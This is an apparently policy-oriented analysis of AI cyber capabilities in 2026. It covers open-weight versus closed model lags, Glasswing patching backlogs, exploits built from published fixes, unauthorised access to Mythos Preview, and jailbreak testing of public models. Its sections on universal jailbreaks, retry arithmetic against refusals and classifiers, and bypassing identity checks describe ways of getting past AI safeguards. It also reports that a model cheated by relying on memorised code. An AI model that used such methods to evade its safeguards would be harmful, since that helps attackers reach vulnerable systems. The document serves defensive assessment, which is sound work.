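In October the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI combines scores from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index, whereas AISI matches models on its own private tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scores 165.

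Epoch seems to measure the lag from the spring to October, while AISI measures it from one release to the next. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so Epoch's scores imply a lag of four to five months by AISI's method. The two estimates are therefore closer than their headlines suggest, and Epoch's is not evidence that the lag has grown again.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows as closed models improve and the open one stays the same. By October the best closed models had reached 171 on Epoch's index. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

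Open-weight models look weaker on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The first closed model in which Irregular saw similar progress was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

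The table puts these results on AISI's basis, from release to release. The intervals are approximate.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| "The Last Ones", average progress | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 |
| "The Last Ones", average progress | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5 |
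| "The Last Ones", first complete run | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 |
| Index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 4 to 5 |
| Multi-stage scenarios | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 8 |

Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes changes easier to spot. This problem affects many such tests. Closed models also draw on memory, so the effect on the lag is unclear. But scores on public code probably overstate how well any of these models would do on unfamiliar programs, such as the clinics' private software.

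There is little evidence yet about Kimi K3's successors. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a small independent benchmark, has models attack 100 private web services without seeing the source code, conditions close to those the thief would face. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had solved 12, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 21, and Claude Opus 5 led with 22. These figures suggest hardly any lag between closed and open models for web flaws. However, if the closed models ran with their public safeguards on, refusals may have lowered their scores. Also, neither Mythos nor Astra is among the top five.

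### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai used part of the staged approach for GLM-5.3. When it announced the model in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It was also selling the model through its API and subscriptions, where it could still screen requests.

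The company opposed lasting restrictions, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws.

Two weeks is enough for a partner to run the model on its own code and fix the worst flaws it finds, but many users need longer to install the fixes. The clinic whose technician comes only on Thursdays took three weeks to install a single patch. The two-week delay also added only about a tenth to the existing lag of four to five months.

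Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public, so better safeguards would have had limited value because they could not last. Even unaltered, the safeguards did poorly in a competitor's tests, where Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time.

Testing before release, unlike later testing, leaves the developer able to keep the weights private. But Z.ai announced a date for publishing them before the tests were over, so it is doubtful how much the decision depended on the results. A longer delay would have helped defenders more. If Z.ai had waited three months, the lag on Epoch's index would have been seven or eight months instead of four or five, provided no other developer published an equally good model first. As far as is publicly known, no government required even the two-week delay. The White House's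 voluntary framework so far leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Weaker models with better harnesses

All these lags assume a particular harness. An attacker who builds a better harness might get a newer closed model's results from an older open model, and so wait less. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that offensive capability belongs to the model, the harness and the test together, and concludes that restricting a model is necessary but not sufficient.

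Their own experiment used a model small enough to run on a laptop, with 1.2 billion parameters compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine different vulnerabilities in it, along with harmless code that looked suspicious. Their full pipeline gave several copies of the model different roles and combined them with conventional tools, including one that searched for known patterns of bad code and another that fed the program test inputs, many of them prepared by hand, and watched for memory errors. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

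Then the researchers removed the handmade inputs, the pattern search and a step that tidied up the model's labels. The model could not trigger a crash for any of the nine. It pointed to the right line for two and named the right type of flaw for only one of those.

The gap between nine and zero is poor evidence that a harness makes a weak model strong, because conventional tools did almost all the work. Another component had already found the one flaw credited to the model in the full pipeline. The researchers had also revised the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, and they say that the perfect score does not generalise. The experiment does show how easily a tester can credit a model with work that its harness did.

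AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses, is stronger evidence. Riegler and colleagues report that its developers ran it on a production web browser with an open-weight model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time. It found ten zero-days, and the browser's maker confirmed them all. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The developers also compared public harnesses on 89 general computer tasks, using the same model throughout, and success rates ranged from 20% to 80%.

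The browser search ran on 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost roughly $65,000, plus pay for someone skilled enough to run the search. A criminal group could afford this, but most individuals could not.

### Searching for a flaw and recognising one

AISLE drew a similar conclusion from its April test, arguing that much of the capability lies in the system around the model. In that test, small open-weight models recognised some of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found when shown the relevant code. AISLE sells such a system, and by June it claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

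Identifying a flaw is much easier when somebody else has already picked out the faulty function, because there are no false alarms from sound functions to rule out. Suppose the clinics' software has 20,000 functions and only one lacks the check. A small model that always recognises the flaw but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions would report about 1,000 problems, only one of them real.

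A harness can filter out false alarms by automatically testing each reported flaw. This works well for memory errors, because a crash is easy to detect. The clinics' service doesn't crash when it sends someone a stranger's test results, so the harness would need rules for who may see each document. The tiny model in Riegler and colleagues' experiment could not have worked out those rules, though a model like GLM-5.3 might. AISLE's result therefore makes Mythos look less exceptional at understanding a flaw than at finding one.

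Much of the evidence on the lag measures how well models exploit known vulnerabilities, not how well they find new ones. ExploitBench, for example, gives the model a vulnerable program together with the patch that fixes it, as CAISI explains. Such tests are a better guide to how soon attackers could build exploits from published fixes than to how soon they could find zero-days. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits.

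### What a restriction buys against different attackers

Novices depend most on the model, because they cannot build a harness or notice when the model is wrong. Restricting the strongest model should therefore hold them back for the whole lag, and perhaps longer, until somebody packages an open-weight model with a good harness. But restricting Mythos does not prevent attacks that older models can already carry out. The man in Addis Ababa who hacked companies with two closed models from late 2025 often gave them only vague instructions. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine.

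Criminal groups can shorten the wait by paying for computing, hiring someone to build a harness, and starting from published fixes instead of searching for new flaws. AgentFlow suggests that such a group could find serious zero-days with an open-weight model well below the frontier. A restriction probably delays a group determined to do this by less than four to seven months, though many criminals adopt new tools slowly. Some attackers already use open tools. According to Axios, researchers at the security firm Dream reported in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

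States need a restricted model least, because they employ people who can find zero-days and build harnesses without it. Riegler and colleagues see this as a serious problem for restrictions, because policy is aimed mainly at states and organised crime, and both have the expertise to build a harness. They accept that restrictions gain time, but more against particular exploits than against the general level of capability.

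Restricting access to a model hinders ordinary thieves, because mediocre attackers have to wait for a model that can carry out most of an attack for them. Clinics have more to fear from a large number of these attackers than from a foreign intelligence service. Even a skilled state group gains from automation, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed. Without the best model, such a group could probably still break into the same targets, but it would need more staff or have to run fewer attacks at once.

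## Whether defenders can use the head start

After a model finds the missing check in the clinics' software, somebody still has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it to the maintainers, write a fix, release it in a new version and get the clinics to install it. Until a clinic installs the new version, its patients are not protected, because a thief with an equally good model can still get in.

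Early access helps most with finding flaws and proving that they are real. It helps less with repairing them, and it does nothing to speed up a patch that has to wait for a technician's weekly visit. Six weeks after launching Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. In June it said it would gradually shift its support towards those later steps. According to Anthropic, many partners were by then also using Mythos Preview to write patches.

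### Mozilla's repairs to Firefox

The best evidence that defenders can keep up comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports a total of 423 security fixes that month. In 2025 Mozilla usually shipped 20 to 30 a month, and in February and March 2026 it shipped 60 to 70.

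Of the 423 bugs fixed that month, Mythos Preview found 271 and outside researchers reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the month's fixes.

Mozilla had previously tried reviewing its code with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms. This time its engineers built a harness on top of their fuzzing system and ran many copies of the model at once, each searching one file. The model had to write and run a test that triggered the suspected fault, which filtered out most speculative reports. Staff then removed duplicates, ranked the bugs, fixed them and tested the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code.

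Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases a high rating on how the program crashes and generally doesn't build an exploit to confirm that an attacker could use the bug. One such bug is seldom enough to take over Firefox, because the browser confines each website to a sandbox, so fixing the 271 bugs did not close 271 separate ways into a user's computer. However, some of the bugs allowed an escape from the sandbox, and fuzzers rarely find bugs of that kind. At least two of the 271 had been in the code for 15 years or more.

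It is hard to say how much of this Mozilla owes to early access. Opus 4.6, a public model, led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, compared with 271 from Mythos Preview two versions later. Mozilla had also greatly improved its harness in between, and it credits both the harness and the better model. Mozilla also has advantages that most maintainers lack, including paid engineers, years of investment in automated testing and a browser that updates itself.

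Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is optimistic about defenders' prospects. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one bug, while defenders had to find them all. That advantage shrinks if a model makes every bug easy to find, and a program has a finite number of bugs. Mozilla had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher could not have found. It acknowledges one risk, that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand and its bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

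### How much maintainers have repaired elsewhere

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. Its figures for 2 November show where the backlog is (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
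| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, up from 6% in May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports that month. Between the two counts, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and repaired about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have. The true figures are probably somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

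Outside firms confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings through that route. Other people had already reported some of the rest. Anthropic says many others are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German news site KIberblick, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released. The higher number is the better measure of repairs, but it still leaves nearly nine in ten reported flaws open.

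Neither count includes the vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners find and quietly fix in their own products, so outsiders cannot calculate a repair rate for the whole programme. The rate is probably above 12%, because companies can repair their own code without waiting for volunteers. For example, customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, although they used Opus 4.7, a public model.

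Open-source maintainers have accepted tested patches from OpenAI's Patch the Planet, part of Daybreak, for about a quarter of the issues it identified. That is higher than the 12%, but these programmes select and count issues differently, so the gap may not mean much.

### What the reports cost maintainers

By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Wrong or exaggerated reports also take up maintainers' time. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

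In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, described how five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos came down to one low-severity vulnerability after hours of checking. VulnCheck reports that curl has since judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rejecting 19 and confirming six, all of low severity. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts. This spares the maintainers the work of handling them in secret, but it shows attackers the flaws before there is a fix.

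Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle. The service sends unreviewed findings, and Anthropic recommends it only to projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This makes small volunteer projects poor candidates.

Careful checking before a report seems to help. KIberblick runs an AI-assisted search and checks each finding before sending maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But a project that small can choose its targets, and checking Anthropic's 37,966 candidates as carefully would take far more reviewers than Anthropic has.

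### How a published fix helps attackers

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, but turning that information into an exploit used to take scarce experts days or weeks. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In a 2020 study by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published vulnerabilities.

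In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how fast Anthropic's models could develop N-day exploits with their safeguards off. An N-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers have disclosed but some users have not yet patched.

| Published patches | Working exploits by Mythos Preview | Time or cost | Best public model, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
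| 18 for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 8 | First in under an hour, all in about 12 hours | 2 |
| 21 for the Windows kernel | 8 | $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each | 0 |

These Firefox patches were public for a median of 19 days before the release containing them. Mythos Preview would have had its first exploit 18 days before users could get the fixed version. Windows updates reach 90% of the devices on one of Microsoft's managed services in about a week, and the service forces a restart only on day 11.

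The Windows exploits gave full control of a machine to anyone with an ordinary account on it. The model succeeded with one flaw that Microsoft had publicly rated unlikely to be exploited. But each of these exploits is only part of an attack. The Firefox ones worked against the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox. An attacker would also still need to find victims and avoid detection.

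Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack the whole Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes fixes in the source code before it ships them to users, and the model used these fixes to build working exploits for all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The exploits could read files on the computer of anyone who visited the test page. Ament and colleagues put the computing cost at about $1,000 per version. They gave the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

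That price leaves out most of what Epoch spent. Its work on Firefox cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Epoch spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without a successful attack, though it does not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider hosting the model blocked the work.

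These results change how much a head start helps defenders. In May, few attackers had a model that could turn a fix into an exploit overnight, so Mozilla could publish hundreds of fixes at fairly low risk. Since GLM-5.3 came out, anyone with some money and patience has been able to try. Maintainers have yet to repair thousands of flaws, and publishing those fixes will now be riskier than if they had done so by the summer. Leaving the flaws unfixed is no safer, because attackers can search for them too.

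Mozilla now releases its smaller Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, but a week is still longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. That is easy for a company with private code but harder for open-source maintainers, who mostly work in public. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents weaken embargoes, which are agreements to keep a flaw quiet until its fix is ready, because the agents can build exploits from public clues about the flaw.

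Maintainers may also fix the newest version of a program but forget to copy the fix into older versions that people still use. Bressers (2026) notes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that these omissions used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

A recent repair of PHP, the programming language behind many websites, shows how defenders can reduce the danger. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others spent two months preparing protections together before anyone announced the flaws. Those protections could cover some websites before their owners installed anything. But several organisations worked for two months on just two flaws, which is far too much work to repeat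 thousands of times.

### A six-month head start in dates

Suppose a developer gives defenders a restricted model on 1 April, and an equally capable open-weight model appears on 1 October. On 1 May, defenders find one flaw in a browser that updates itself and another in an industrial controller that engineers service once a year.

The browser timetable uses the two-week average for a serious patch and the 19-day median wait for a Firefox release. It assumes three days for checking and a week for most users to update. The controller's times are invented, but they allow for a manufacturer that must test a repair on several kinds of machine.

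| Step | Browser | Industrial controller |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 1 May | 1 May |
| Confirm and report it | 4 May | 15 May |
| Repair it | 18 May | 14 July |
| Ship the new version | 6 June | 28 July |
| Install it | Most users by 13 June | At each machine's next service, up to 28 July of the next year |
| Position on 1 October | Most users protected for 110 days | About 18% of machines protected |

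It takes 43 days to go from finding a flaw in the browser to installing the fix, so even if the maintainers found a flaw in mid-August, the fix would reach most users before the head start ends.

The controller's manufacturer does nothing wrong, but if services are spread evenly over the year, only machines serviced in the 65 days before 1 October have the fix by then. A factory serviced in mid-July would stay exposed until the following July. Better AI would barely help, because even if the manufacturer had shipped the fix on 1 April, the first day of the head start, only half the machines would have it six months later.

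A five-month head start would be closer to the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The browser's users would still have their fix 80 days before it ended, but fewer than one in ten factory controllers would have theirs by the end. Factories would gain more from an extra service visit than from another month of restricted access.

Xiao and colleagues expect the same trouble with medical devices, which also tend to have fixed maintenance dates. The software blogger jyn argued in September that the remaining hard part was deploying fixes rather than writing them, because critical systems often need an in-person visit or a carefully staged update. Owners of such equipment can use the head start to cut off remote access, separate the machines from the office network and monitor the remaining traffic. These measures don't depend on a patch, and they would also protect against undiscovered flaws.

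### What would show that a head start reduced intrusions

Anthropic stops counting when maintainers release a patch, which the company says does not guarantee wide installation. jyn wants maintainers to measure the time from the report of a flaw to the adoption of its fix. For each serious flaw, researchers could compare the date when 90% of machines had the fix with the date when an unrestricted model could first exploit the flaw. Browser makers could track installation fairly easily because their software regularly checks for updates, but makers of industrial equipment often don't know which version a customer is running.

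Researchers could also run an open-weight model on two versions of the same program, one from when the head start began and one from when it ended. If GLM-5.3 found 40 serious flaws in April's version and only five in September's, defenders would have removed most of the flaws an attacker with that model could use. The test would have to account for flaws in new code and for the chance that the model's training data included the published fixes.

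Fewer flaws may not mean fewer break-ins. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The firm takes this as a sign that the flaws were not much use to attackers, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed useful flaws in time. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare these flaws with equally serious ones, in similar programs, that nobody had searched for early. If attackers exploited a much larger share of the comparison flaws, that would be evidence that the head start prevented some attacks.

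Glasswing's expansion offers another comparison. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April and about 150 more joined in June, while many makers of similar software had to wait until October. Investigators of break-ins usually try to establish how the intruder got in, so they could compare how often intruders exploited each group's software before and after GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic chose the most critical software first, and attackers probably favour it too, so the change within each group would matter more than the totals.

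The total number of intrusions would be a poor guide to whether defenders used the head start, because cheap automation could raise it even while early repairs prevented many attacks. For the clinics, it would help to know how many intrusions exploited a flaw that already had a fix, and how long that fix had been available but not installed.

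## How well identity checks and safeguards keep attackers out

Defenders' head start ends early if attackers can use the restricted model. Attackers could get past the checks on who may use it, or jailbreak a version that is open to anyone. People did both in the first half of 2026, each time within days of a launch, although neither case is known to have led to an attack.

### Getting past an identity check

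An attacker could apply for verified access in somebody else's name. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains office staff to spot online fraud, hired a software engineer who had passed a background check and four video interviews. He was a North Korean using a stolen American identity, and the company found out only when his new work laptop started loading malware. Anthropic usually promises individual applicants a decision in two days, so it will struggle to check them more thoroughly than an employer would.

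Stealing an account requires less deception than posing as a legitimate customer. The French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media needed only API keys that belonged to honest customers. Hardware security keys prevent most login theft, but malware on a researcher's computer can still send requests through a session she has already opened.

Some people who would pass the checks are criminals. In December 2025, two American security professionals, one of whom had managed responses to intrusions, pleaded guilty to taking part in ransomware attacks on American companies. An identity check would have confirmed their names and profession, but it might still have deterred them because every request would have been linked to their names.

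An attacker can also avoid the check altogether by going through one of the developer's suppliers, which is how outsiders reached Mythos Preview.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Anthropic's Mythos model on 7 April, the day the company announced Project Glasswing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They belonged to a Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group got in partly by using that person's access.

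The group guessed the rest, working out where the model was located from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group therefore relied on weaknesses at two outside companies, and Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners made no difference.

The group used Mythos Preview regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a supplier's systems. That wording suggests Anthropic may have learned of the problem from the press. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that supplier.

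Harmless use is hard for a monitoring system to detect. Anthropic might have caught the group sooner if it had used the model on the clinics' software, but a thief could also have found the missing check in an afternoon and left. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access once it knew, because it had kept the weights.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 86%. Anthropic later limited its top tier to 25 users per organisation, which reduces this risk but would not have stopped a contractor. Lindner also said that China must already have broken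 in, but this is a guess, and his only evidence was how easily a Discord group had done it.

### What happened to Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a program that imitates an intruder inside a network, has the longest record of any attack tool sold only to approved buyers. It went on sale in 2012. Its makers screened customers and charged thousands of dollars a year, but criminals obtained copies and removed the licence controls. In 2022 Google's researchers found 34 release versions in circulation. The pirated copies were usually at least one release behind the version on sale, so the vetting did delay criminals' access to the newest features.

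A serious crackdown began only in 2023, when Microsoft, the tool's owner Fortra and a healthcare security group obtained a US court order against servers that ran pirated copies. In June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it detected had fallen by 80% in two years.

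That success came after a decade of abuse. Attacks may have fallen by much less than 80%, because criminals could switch to similar tools, some of them free.

The comparison with Cobalt Strike overstates the risk from a hosted model. A pirated copy of Cobalt Strike runs without its maker's help, whereas a stolen login to Mythos stops working when Anthropic cancels it. Stolen model weights would be a closer match, and probably worse. Police could find pirated copies of Cobalt Strike because each one needs an internet control server with recognisable traits, but a thief could run a stolen model on rented machines that look like anyone else's.

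### Tests of public models

Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, so its safeguards have to work without an identity check. Testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a jailbreak is universal if the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests. A narrow jailbreak works only in a particular setting.

Before the launch in June, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking the safeguards, and they spent more than 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak. Professional testers also found no universal jailbreak for long autonomous tasks, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first session. One outside partner sent Fable harmful cyber requests in single messages, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests.

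Anthropic also let an automated attacker try to get past Fable's safeguards for up to 400 turns, restarting or rewinding whenever Fable blocked it. Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks in this test were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had seen no attacks succeed on more realistic ones. Amazon's researchers then found the bypass that led to the export directive. Anthropic considers that bypass narrow.

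A thousand hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak is statistically compatible with a rate of about one every 333 hours. Ten people working full time would put in that many hours in less than a week. This estimate treats every hour as equally productive, though an expert's hour is worth far more than a beginner's. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but it wants them to be slow and expensive enough to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

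In July, the research non-profit FAR.AI published an independent comparison of four models under the same attacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes how the testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, one covering cyberattacks and four covering weapons.

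| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost of breaking Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone. More than three-quarters of the experts' combinations worked on the model in at least one field.

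An attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That would deter a bored teenager, but the thief who expected about $90,000 from 300 clinics might consider it a reasonable investment. Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the estimate is little help in predicting what a skilled and patient attacker would have to spend.

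A major concern is that an attacker refused by one model will try another. How much that matters depends on what the other model can do. An attacker who gives up on Fable and jailbreaks Grok gets Grok's capabilities, not Mythos's, and could have downloaded GLM-5.2 without needing a jailbreak. Weak safeguards do the most damage when the model they are meant to protect is also among the best at hacking.

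Results from November show the same spread between models. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report that their company, Scale AI, tested current models with 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

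### What a refusal rate means when the attacker can retry

In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these fixed tests use prompts that other AI models wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to score poorly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which makes Astra's improvement more convincing. The tests measure only the model's own refusals, which are one of several safeguards, and leave out the classifiers that screen the released product.

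On that layer alone, 8.5% of attempts got through. If attempts were independent, the thief would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 93% chance in thirty. Against Sol, the thief would reach 93% in five tries. Astra's training would therefore require about six times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is useful but would not reliably keep the thief out.

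Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than this calculation suggests, while one who keeps sending variations on a trick the model can detect may never succeed. OpenAI has a stricter test that accounts for this by having attackers talk with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

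Every failed attempt also leaves a record. Suppose the provider closes an account after five attempts. The thief has a 36% chance of success before the ban if Astra's refusals are the only safeguard. A classifier that catches nine in ten of the answers that slip through lowers his chance to about 4%, but that chance rises to about 35% if he can open ten accounts. How much protection the classifier gives therefore depends on how quickly the provider reacts and how hard it is to get a new account.

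Safeguards on newer models fail less often per attempt, at least in fields other than cybersecurity. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of success. At that rate, an attacker would need about 50 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The rate for cyberattacks may differ, because a request for an exploit looks much more like ordinary work than a request for nerve gas does.

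Success rates can also exaggerate the danger. Riegler and colleagues had five small models attack two older ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 225 times each. An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found nothing a criminal could act on. The judge had often mistaken a neatly structured refusal for compliance. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 60.9% of attacks as successful and the researcher counted 45.8%, so the danger was mostly real.

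Only one person read the answers, and only one of the three tasks was about hacking. Automated graders using a published scoring guide did find a few harmful answers from Claude. The experiment is still a good reason to check what an attacker received before treating a jailbreak as a breach.

### How the severity scale works

In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about the jailbreak behind the export directive and had no agreed way to judge how serious it was. Once Fable was back online, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, according to Quartz (2026). The scale grades jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

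| What the scale scores | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools provide | Expert-level work, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs much effort and skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or remains secret | Already public |

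The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall, however broad, easy or public it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

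As Riegler and colleagues describe the rule, a public tool counts only if it gets an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help. In the clinics' case, a jailbreak that gets Fable to find the missing check scores zero if a free model finds it just as easily in the same code. If the free model finds it only after someone has picked out the right function, as in AISLE's test, the jailbreak has helped the thief.

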